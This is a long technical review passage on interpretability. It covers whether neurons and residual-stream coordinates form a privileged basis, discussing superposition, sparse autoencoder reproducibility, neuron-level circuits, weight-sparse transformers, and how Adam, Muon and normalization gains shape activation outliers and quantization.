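Suppose the next layer recovers each feature by projecting onto its direction and applying a ReLU. If only b is present, the projections are 1 for b and −0.5 for a and c, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. But if all three are present at equal strength, the vectors add up to zero, so the layer outputs zero for all three. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at a time.

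Even when b is the only feature present, both coordinates are nonzero. No rotation can give each feature its own axis, because rotations preserve the 120-degree angles between the features. A network that uses superposition can therefore be very sparse in its features without being sparse in its neurons or in any other set of perpendicular axes.

Forré proves that the data still determine the directions if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two lie along the same line. This holds even when the sources outnumber the dimensions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) notes that the guarantee fails if two sources are Gaussian. But when the sources outnumber the dimensions, knowing the directions isn't enough to recover the sources on a given input, because there are more unknowns than equations.

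Feature sparsity can make up for the missing equations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's representation of an input x is exactly

f(x) = Az(x)

where A has M columns, more than the number of dimensions, and at most K entries of z(x) are nonzero, all of them positive. They don't assume independence. They require instead that no combination of up to 2K columns comes close to canceling out, and that every set of K features occurs together in a wide enough range of strengths. Under these conditions, no other equally large dictionary of directions can describe every input with at most K features. A smaller dictionary that still described every input exactly would need at least 2K features for some of them.

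Rotating the activations replaces A with RA and preserves all of these conditions, so the directions are covariant. Like ICA, the theorem gives neurons no special role. It also shows only that sparse features would be unique if they existed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the premise, since methods for finding features often disagree.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

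The usual method is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse, either by penalizing non-sparse z or by allowing only the k largest entries to be nonzero (a TopK SAE).

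If we rotate the activations h to Rh, we can replace W_enc with W_enc Rᵀ, W_dec with RW_dec and b_dec with Rb_dec. The features z and the reconstruction error stay the same, so a good SAE for the original model becomes an equally good one for the rotated model, whatever the neuron axes are. But SAEs still depend on lengths and angles, and an uneven stretch changes these, making errors in some directions count for more than before. In an attention head's value space, the weights can absorb any invertible matrix, including an uneven stretch, so two versions of the same model could favor different SAE features.

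A bigger practical problem is that SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

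Later results are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

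Removing the stable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensates for how rarely unstable features are active. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Their individual directions changed from seed to seed, but together they occupied a similar subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs were often choosing different axes within the same region. This is the original problem on a smaller scale, and again only claims about the subspace hold up.

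Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes and on different collections of text, using two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components, the directions of greatest variance, usually had no overlap and never more than 15%. These results support the idea that common features have directions of their own, at least in these models, but leave it unclear whether rarer features do.

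Stability doesn't prove that the model uses a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that automated methods can produce plausible explanations of SAE features even for a network with random weights. And stable SAE directions could lie on the neuron axes or off them.

In MLPs, many sparse features align with individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 publicly available transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Transcoder features can point in any direction, yet in late layers a substantial fraction of the active ones had weights closely aligned with a single neuron of the original MLP. The other features varied more between training runs and didn't match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. Transcoders reconstructed the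 output and recovered fine-grained concepts better, but a pruned set of the MLP's own neurons replaced the layer more faithfully.

This is good evidence for the neuron basis because the method found neurons without a built-in preference for them. The result is also consistent with superposition, since many transcoder features had no matching neuron.

### Small circuits of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that can produce a particular behavior when everything else is switched off. Researchers had mostly built circuits from SAE features or large components such as attention heads because they assumed circuits of neurons would be too large to understand. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this assumption using Llama 3.1 8B.

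Their main test was subject–verb agreement. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and its score m is how strongly it prefers "have" over "has". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit contributed to the score. They kept the units with the highest estimates, fixed all the others at their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. A circuit C gets a faithfulness score of

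(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Fixing only the circuit's units and leaving the rest alone should bring the same ratio down to 0.

#### The effect of where the units are

Arora and colleagues first compared circuits of MLP activations (the neurons) with circuits of MLP outputs (the values the layer adds to the residual stream), using the same method to estimate contributions in both. The activation circuits were about 100 times smaller. They also found a similar difference in two Gemma 2 models.

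Their proposed explanation is that the elementwise nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis, while the outputs have none. That fits the algebra, but the activations and outputs differ in more than their basis. The output is W_down a, so it has fewer coordinates than a, and its units have a different role in the network. The highest-scoring output units were also concentrated in the last two layers, whereas the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model, so some of the hundredfold difference could come from which layers the units are in.

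#### The effect of how contributions are estimated

The first comparison used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient of the score as a unit's activation moves from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. With this method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which needs a single gradient calculation through a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats attention patterns, normalization factors and part of the MLP nonlinearity as constants, but they tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

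RelP closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and the reverse test gave a similar result. RelP also improved circuits of MLP outputs and of residual-stream coordinates, and slightly improved circuits of SAE features from MLP outputs. So the neurons matched SAEs because of both a better location and a better method. The SAEs came from MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, so the comparison was not between two bases for the same activations.

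#### The missing rotation

The agreement experiments don't include a rotated control like those in the vision experiments, so they can't isolate the effect of the axes. But we can work out roughly what such a control would find. RelP scores a neuron by multiplying Δᵢ, the difference in its activation between the two sentences, by gᵢ, the gradient. Rotating both vectors leaves the total unchanged:

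(RΔ)·(Rg) = Δ·g

But the rotation changes how the total is divided among the units. Suppose one neuron has Δ = 1 and g = 1, and all the others have zero for both. After a rotation, unit i gets a share of uᵢ², where u is the neuron's direction in the new coordinates. In a layer of about 14,000 neurons, a random rotation would give each unit an average share of about 1/14,000.

A circuit of 200 neurons would therefore almost certainly grow if we rotated the layer. The random-rotation control would measure that growth, and so how much of the hundredfold difference comes from the axes. It couldn't show that neurons are the best axes, since a random rotation is a weak baseline.

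*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a control like this, in MLPs trained on inputs whose parts have known roles. It scores how specialized each neuron's incoming weights are, then repeats the measurement after randomizing the direction of those weights. At the stricter of two cutoffs, at most 0.000025% of neurons counted as specialized on average after randomization. None of the 5,000 randomizations of each trained model matched the original percentage. Training aligned individual neurons with parts of the input in these experiments, but a language model's inputs don't come divided into parts with known roles.

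#### Sparse circuits and readable neurons

Small circuits can be hard to interpret, but Arora and colleagues found some neurons with clear roles. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used a circuit of 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

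They also found neurons that contributed to addition only when the sum ended in a particular digit. As a check, they searched for neurons that tracked remainders after division by numbers such as 3 and 7, which have no role in decimal arithmetic, and found none. Many digit neurons had automatically generated descriptions about something else. For example, the description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents. The neuron probably has more than one use, and its role in addition showed up only on addition problems.

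### Training a network to be sparse

The evidence so far comes from models that were not trained to have sparse weights. By contrast, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also generally kept only a quarter of the activation values at each point where a layer reads, processes or writes information.

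They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections, meaning the nonzero weights between its units. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Two MLP neurons help write two signals to the residual stream. The first signal marks the position of an opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. In another circuit, a single residual-stream coordinate tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from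 this that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would mislead the model and that very long lists would weaken the signal.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream are meaningful here because training limits the number of nonzero weights and activations. A random rotation would turn a matrix that is almost all zeros into one with almost no zeros, so the limit on weights strongly favors the stored coordinates. The limit on activations favors them too, because keeping the largest entries of a vector gives a different result in rotated coordinates. These constraints give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in the ordinary architecture. The experiment shows that coordinate sparsity can make neurons and stream coordinates interpretable, but not that they are interpretable in ordinary models.

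The constraint also requires more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing the total while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both prediction and interpretability, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as a problem. Even in the sparse models, some concepts were spread over several units that also had other functions.

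Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps called bridges to translate between their activations. They changed the value of a single stream coordinate that represented the type of quotation mark in a sparse model, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. A bridge can translate one sparse coordinate into any direction in the ordinary model's stream, so a feature that occupies a single coordinate in the sparse model can be a mixture of many coordinates in the ordinary one.

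## What does the optimizer add where the architecture prefers no basis?

Ordinary training puts no sparsity constraint on the residual stream, and the forward pass permits any rotation of it. Yet the trained coordinates differ from random directions. De Varda and colleagues found that these coordinates match linguistic features and other models' units slightly better than rotated axes do, and Elhage and colleagues found unusually large values on some of the coordinates.

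If some coordinates stand out after training more than random directions do, something in the architecture, the starting weights or the optimizer must treat them differently. This follows from a symmetry argument. The starting weights are usually drawn from independent Gaussians with equal variance, a distribution that looks the same in rotated coordinates. If the architecture also permits every rotation, and the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) is equivariant, meaning that rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training path, then each trained network is exactly as likely as any rotated version of it. No coordinate should then stand out more than a random direction would.

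### How Adam depends on the axes

Gradient descent is equivariant. It changes the weights w by a small multiple η of the gradient g:

w ← w − ηg

If we rotate the weights by R, the gradient g becomes Rg, so each gradient descent step is also rotated by R. The same is true of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data.

Most language models have instead used Adam, or a variant called AdamW that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Apart from a correction in the early steps, Adam's update is

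m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The squaring, square root and division act on each entry separately, so each weight gets its own step size, which is larger if its recent gradients have been small.

Squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first. For example, squaring the entries of (1, 0) leaves it unchanged, and rotating it by 45 degrees then gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5).

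Adam's per-coordinate scaling can change what a model learns. Suppose a model f(x) = w·x starts from w = (0, 0) and has one training example, x = (3, 1), with a target of 1. Every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent moves along that direction and stops at (0.3, 0.1). Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which makes the two entries equal, so it moves along (1, 1) and stops at (0.25, 0.25).

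Rotating the inputs and weights by 45 degrees turns the example into (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent finds the rotated version of its earlier answer. Adam moves along (1, 1) in the new coordinates and stops at about (0.24, 0.24), which is (0.33, 0) in the old ones. Both of Adam's solutions fit the training example, but for the input (0, 1) in the old coordinates, the earlier one gives 0.25 and the new one gives 0.

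Some changes of basis don't affect how Adam trains a network. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs only does the same to Adam's steps. These are the same signed permutations that Sweeney found when the normalization gains must keep their stored form.

Muon, a newer optimizer, adapts its steps without using the axes. It treats the running average of a weight matrix's gradients as a matrix M with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, describe its update as

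W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Muon replaces M = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, which sets all the singular values to 1, so the step is equally large in every singular direction. If a rotation turns M into RM, then U becomes RU and the update becomes RUVᵀ, so Muon is equivariant. In the two-weight example, Muon ends at (0.3, 0.1), as gradient descent does.

### Ruling out other causes

Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam by ruling out other causes. They studied a transformer with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier, and recorded which coordinates had at least one in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, with more in later layers.

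They also used kurtosis as a test because it doesn't depend on a cutoff. They treated the 1,280 entries of one activation vector as a sample, calculated its kurtosis, and averaged the results over many tokens. They didn't subtract 3, so a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 instead of 0. If each feature lies along a random direction, its contribution to the coordinates looks like a set of draws from a Gaussian. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian too, so the kurtosis should be about 3.

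In a vector of 1,000 standard normal entries, adding 50 to a single entry raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 510. A random rotation spreads the 50 over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that their model's kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

High kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features with Gaussian strengths could lie exactly on the axes and still give 3. Kurtosis also measures only the sizes of the entries, so a coordinate that tracked French perfectly but had ordinary values wouldn't raise it.

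They first suspected LayerNorm, so they replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single gain for the whole vector instead of one for each coordinate. The new model performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model's weights and found that the loss, about 3.02 to begin with, changed by much less than it does between random seeds. This ruled out rounding in the forward pass but not during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers:

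- In the "shared rotation" model, every layer used the same rotation to write to the stream and its inverse to read from it.
- In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. In the shared model, the outliers reappeared just before the MLP weights, where the rotation was undone. In the independent model, only small traces of them appeared there, mostly in early layers.

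With a single gain, each rotation cancels when the next layer reads the stream, so the shared model performs the same computation as the original apart from rounding, and its loss was almost bound to stay the same. The outliers followed the coordinates of the weights instead of the coordinates in which the computer stored the stream, which is strong evidence that rounding in the stream did not cause them.

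The independent model's layers no longer had a common set of axes, and its outliers nearly vanished with no loss of performance. So outliers seem to require many layers whose weights share the same coordinates, but a model can perform well without them.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the coordinates. They hadn't trained a model without Adam, and they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

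### Adam compared with SGD

Later researchers ran the missing comparison on a transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale them. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a similar comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still adapts to individual coordinates, but these are no longer the coordinates of the weights. The models in this table also used a single normalization gain and a modified softmax:

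| Optimizer | Perplexity (lower is better) | Kurtosis (Gaussian = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (rescales gradients, no momentum) | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

SGD with momentum gave the best perplexity in the table, so poor training alone doesn't explain the low kurtosis under SGD. OrthoAdam is even better evidence, because it trained for as long as Adam and reached almost the same perplexity, but the outliers disappeared when the optimizer's axes no longer matched those of the weights.

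However, changing the optimizer alone did not remove the outliers. With OrthoAdam and a separate normalization gain for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to 380.9. This fits the symmetry argument, since separate gains also act along the axes. It also complicates the earlier LayerNorm result that removing the gains doesn't remove the outliers under Adam, because the gains can apparently produce outliers without Adam.

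The effect of the softmax is harder to explain. Attention normally uses softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when nothing is relevant, and it often attends to the first token. Kaul and colleagues' version adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head attend to nothing. When they restored the ordinary softmax, kurtosis rose to 323.0 even with OrthoAdam and a single gain.

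In Kaul and colleagues' longer runs with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam's effect depended on the token's position. It reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 for tokens after the first, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 for the first token. Combining OrthoAdam with the modified softmax brought both values to about 10 or lower. Kaul and colleagues describe attention to the first token and outlier activations as unrelated, but the two appear related at the first token in these results.

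#### Large activations and aligned activations

The softmax plausibly explains why some activations become so large. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces outliers to it and suggests that they act as scaling factors. But rotating the stream doesn't change the attention scores, so the softmax can't explain why the large activations lie on coordinate axes.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested one possible use for the large values, which is to limit the gradient that reaches a token during training. A token that many later tokens attend to receives a gradient from each of them. Normalization divides by the size of the stream vector, so a larger vector reduces the gradient that passes back through it. When they removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the size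 of the whole vector, whichever coordinate they removed.

If large activations are useful for this reason, the same length spread over all the coordinates should be just as useful. Consistent with this, the models that Elhage and colleagues trained with independent rotations did just as well without aligned outliers.

Adam probably supplies the alignment, and McClendon and colleagues measured how it keeps outliers in place. A stream coordinate stays large only if training strengthens the weights that write to it faster than weight decay shrinks them. In Pythia-410m, a public language model, the raw gradient supported a growth rate of only about 0.0001, against a decay rate of 0.01. But Adam divides a small, persistent gradient by its own small typical size, which raised growth above decay for the large coordinates and left it near zero for random ones.

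This explains how outliers persist better than it explains where they come from. It doesn't predict which coordinates will end up as outliers, because some that later collapsed had grown about as fast as those that lasted. It also doesn't account for the outliers that Kaul and colleagues found with OrthoAdam, a single gain and the ordinary softmax. No known part of that setup favors the stream's coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues were right to allow for another mechanism.

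### Rotated twins

The outlier experiments show that Adam can make coordinates look special. Singh asked whether the choice of coordinates also affects what a network learns, and began with a test for equivariance. If an update depends only on the current gradient matrix G, it is equivariant exactly when it has the form

update = H(GGᵀ)G

where H is any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. A rotation Q turns G into GQ. Since GQ(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, the matrix H doesn't change and the update simply gains a factor of Q. Optimizers with memory, such as those with momentum, need separate treatment.

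Singh sorted nine optimizers in this way. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam are equivariant, while Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor are not. Scalar-Adam replaces Adam's separate averages v with one average over all the weights.

Singh used both groups of optimizers to reconstruct a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. The model represented the matrix as a product UVᵀ, which stays the same when U and V are rotated together. Many matrices fitted the measurements, so the optimizer determined which one the model found. The error was at most 0.313 in every run with an equivariant optimizer and at least 0.337 in every run with the others. On larger problems, Shampoo and signum no longer fitted this pattern.

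Singh attributes about 30% of the gap in error between Adam and scalar-Adam to the broken symmetry and the rest to Adam's unequal step sizes. Adam's error was 0.570 and scalar-Adam's was 0.201. A version of Adam that kept different step sizes for different rows but was otherwise equivariant had an error of 0.461.

Singh then trained pairs of small transformers, each with two layers with four attention heads, to add numbers modulo 47. Before training, Singh rotated the queries and keys of every head in one model of each pair, which leaves the attention scores unchanged. Both models therefore started with the same function, and they were trained on the same data in the same order. For comparison, Singh trained another pair that differed only by random noise of about one part in ten million.

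With Adam, the rotated twins' outputs differed at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as the noisy pair's. By the end, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed as close as the noisy pair. Muon's rotated twins drifted apart later, but so did its noisy pair, which suggests numerical error rather than a preference for certain axes.

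These rotations leave the product W_QᵀW_K unchanged, so the 56% figure can't be explained by the twins learning the same attention patterns in different coordinates. An invariant measurement could distinguish them by the end, though none could have at the start. Even someone who cares only about a network's invariant properties therefore needs the coordinates to explain how those properties arose.

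Averaging the weights of twins trained with Adam also raised the loss on a text task by 0.052, even after Singh rotated one to match the other as closely as possible. Averaging twins trained with equivariant optimizers did not raise the loss. Neither did averaging copies that shared a short initial period of training, so the increase may not occur with fine-tuned copies of one model.

These rotations were inside the attention heads, not in the residual stream. The algebra of Adam's update is the same in both places, but the 56% figure comes from a very small network on an artificial task and may not hold for large language models.

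### Does Adam train worse in rotated coordinates?

Elhage and colleagues could rotate each layer's connection to the stream without harming performance, but other researchers have found that rotation slows Adam down. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50. They rotated the gradients, let Adam calculate its step, and rotated the step back. The effect depended on which weights the rotation mixed:

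| Type of rotation | Weights that it mixes | Effect on the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | Those leading into the same neuron | No significant harm |
| Input-wise | Those leaving the same neuron | Slower |
| Layer-wise | All those in one layer's matrix | Slower still |
| Global | All the weights in the network | GPT-2 16% slower, vision transformer 96% slower |

Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, found that Adam trained GPT-2 much more slowly after a rotation of all its weights. After the rotation, Adam even did worse than an equivariant method with one shared adaptive step size. Rotation barely affected Adam's training of a ResNet.

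Mixing weights can remove the benefit of Adam's separate step sizes. Suppose two weights have independent gradients with typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. Adam rescales both to about 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both gradients have a typical size of about 7, so Adam divides both by 7, and its steps along the second weight's original direction become about 70 times smaller. Maes and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, where Adam's averages of squared gradients were more alike after a global rotation.

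Elhage and colleagues mixed far fewer kinds of weights, and never weights from different layers. In a matrix that reads from the stream, their rotation mixes only the weights leading into the same MLP neuron, which is the harmless output-wise case. In a matrix that writes to the stream, it mixes only the weights leaving the same MLP neuron. That is an input-wise rotation, but Maes and colleagues applied input-wise rotations throughout the network, including to the matrices that read from the stream.

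The stream's coordinates also start out interchangeable, so their gradients probably have similar sizes at first, and mixing them with a rotation hurts Adam's performance little. A rotation of the whole parameter space also mixes weights whose gradients can be very different, such as a weight in an attention layer and one in the embedding of a rare word. This would explain why Adam can depend on the axes of the whole parameter space without depending much on those of the stream, though no one seems to have compared the two types of rotation in the same model.

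OrthoAdam uses a separate random rotation for each set of parameters, much like a layer-wise rotation, but Kaul and colleagues found almost no effect on final perplexity. This fits less well with the results of Maes and colleagues, but they measured training speed, and a modest slowdown might be hard to detect in final perplexity.

The ordinary coordinates aren't the best ones for Adam either. When Maes and colleagues rotated each layer of GPT-2 to match the singular directions of its gradient, updating the rotation every 200 steps, Adam trained faster than it did without rotation. As in de Varda and colleagues' search for better axes, the ordinary coordinates did better than random ones in some comparisons but worse than axes that researchers had chosen for the purpose.

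Rotation can also change what Adam learns, as the two-weight example showed. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane. On the original data, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. After they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, which was worse than gradient descent's. Earlier researchers had designed the task to show Adam learning a better boundary than gradient descent, so this reversal doesn't establish how sensitive Adam usually is to rotation.

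### Do the coordinates carry meaning?

An optimizer could make a coordinate unusually large without making it represent anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect this is true of the outliers, because the same coordinates are large for every input. McClendon and colleagues found that the same three coordinates were the largest in their small model across ten unrelated passages.

Which coordinates become large is mostly chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, had no coordinates in common among their top three. In the original version, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. So Adam favors directions that lie along coordinate axes, but no particular axis in advance, and the early part of training determines which ones become large. The training method therefore explains why the outliers lie on coordinate axes, but not why coordinate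 357 is one of them in a particular run.

Robinson and Bonner's result in image networks bears more closely on what the units represent. They used a network's units to predict brain scans of a person looking at photographs, kept only the units with the largest weights in the prediction, and tested how well those units alone predicted new scans. A random rotation affects predictions from a few units but not from the full set. In some vision transformers, a small set of original units predicted better than the same number of rotated ones, and as well as the same number of principal components, even though the layer outputs had no nonlinearity.

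The effect also depended on training, so the architecture can't fully explain it. With the same transformer architecture, networks that learned to match images with text, or from images without labels, had more specialized units than networks trained to classify labeled images. Robinson and Bonner suggest optimizers like Adam as a possible cause, but they compared training methods, not optimizers, so the result doesn't establish Adam's role.

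The same gap remains for language models. Adam is a reasonable explanation for the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the stream's original coordinates, but the experiments with SGD and OrthoAdam measured only the size of activations. Comparing the original coordinates with rotated ones in models trained with equivariant optimizers would show whether the advantage disappears along with the outliers.

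### Models trained with Muon

Muon is equivariant and trains language models efficiently, so it allows these ideas to be tested at a larger scale. Qu and colleagues list Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the models pretrained with it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. But developers normally use Muon only for the weight matrices inside the network, and train the embeddings, the output projection and the scalar parameters with AdamW.

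Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to remove the outliers, which make low-precision arithmetic less accurate. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using Muon, a single gain in each normalization layer, and a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread out large values. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model.

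The model card from dmis-lab, the group that released the models, reports the effect of each change in versions trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Optimizer | Single gain | Embedding matrix | Excess kurtosis (Gaussian = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 |
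| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Switching only the inner matrices to Muon reduced the kurtosis by 13%, while switching the embeddings too reduced it by 80%. This makes sense because the embeddings supply the stream's initial value, so any large values Adam creates on particular coordinates of the embeddings reach every later layer through the stream.

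The kurtosis was far from zero even with Muon throughout, most likely because of the separate gains. The table doesn't include a model with Muon throughout and a single gain, which would be the cleanest test of the symmetry argument. Still, the results agree with those of Kaul and colleagues. Both the optimizer and the gains can single out coordinates, and removing only one leaves many outliers in place.

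Muon also treats all directions in an MLP's hidden layer alike, so it doesn't itself push features to line up with neurons there. If features still line up with neurons in models trained with Muon, the elementwise nonlinearity becomes a much more likely cause.

The usual combination of Muon and Adam probably still leaves a privileged basis in the residual stream. The 1,575.12 result comes from a model trained with that combination, though the model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Interpretability researchers can't safely assume that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary just because a model was trained with Muon.

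## Can two networks with the same function differ in ways that matter?

Two networks that compute the same function can respond quite differently when people round their numbers to save memory, run them on noisy hardware or train them further. The case against neuron-level findings assumes that a claim about a model should hold for every network that computes the same function. That assumption would be hard to dispute if people only gave networks inputs and read their outputs.

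A difference in response could depend on the coordinate axes, which would be evidence that individual neurons matter, or only on a layer's geometry, meaning its lengths and angles. To find out which, we can rotate the layer, adjust the neighboring weights to compensate, and repeat the treatment. If the response changes, the axes matter. Otherwise, the response supports only claims that would still hold after a rotation.

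### Rounding to four bits

Language models usually store each number in 16 bits. Quantization cuts this to as few as 4, which makes a model smaller and faster but less accurate. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) quantizes a vector of activations by dividing its largest absolute value by 7, the largest whole number in the 4-bit format, and rounding every entry to the nearest multiple of the result. It also clips the largest values slightly.

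One large coordinate widens the gaps between these multiples. For the activation vector (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.9), the step is 14/7 = 2, so the three small entries round to zero. The resulting vector, (14, 0, 0, 0), uses only two of the 15 levels from −7 to 7.

Now rotate the vector first, using the matrix with rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). This is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, so it spreads any single large value evenly. The vector becomes

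(7.55, 5.85, 7.25, 7.35)

and the step falls to about 1.08. Rounding gives (7.55, 5.39, 7.55, 7.55), and undoing the rotation gives (14.02, 1.08, −1.08, 1.08). The small entries now have the right signs and roughly the right sizes, and the length of the error vector has fallen from 1.35 to 0.58. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates the effect is much stronger, because a single value of 14 would add only about 0.22 to each coordinate.

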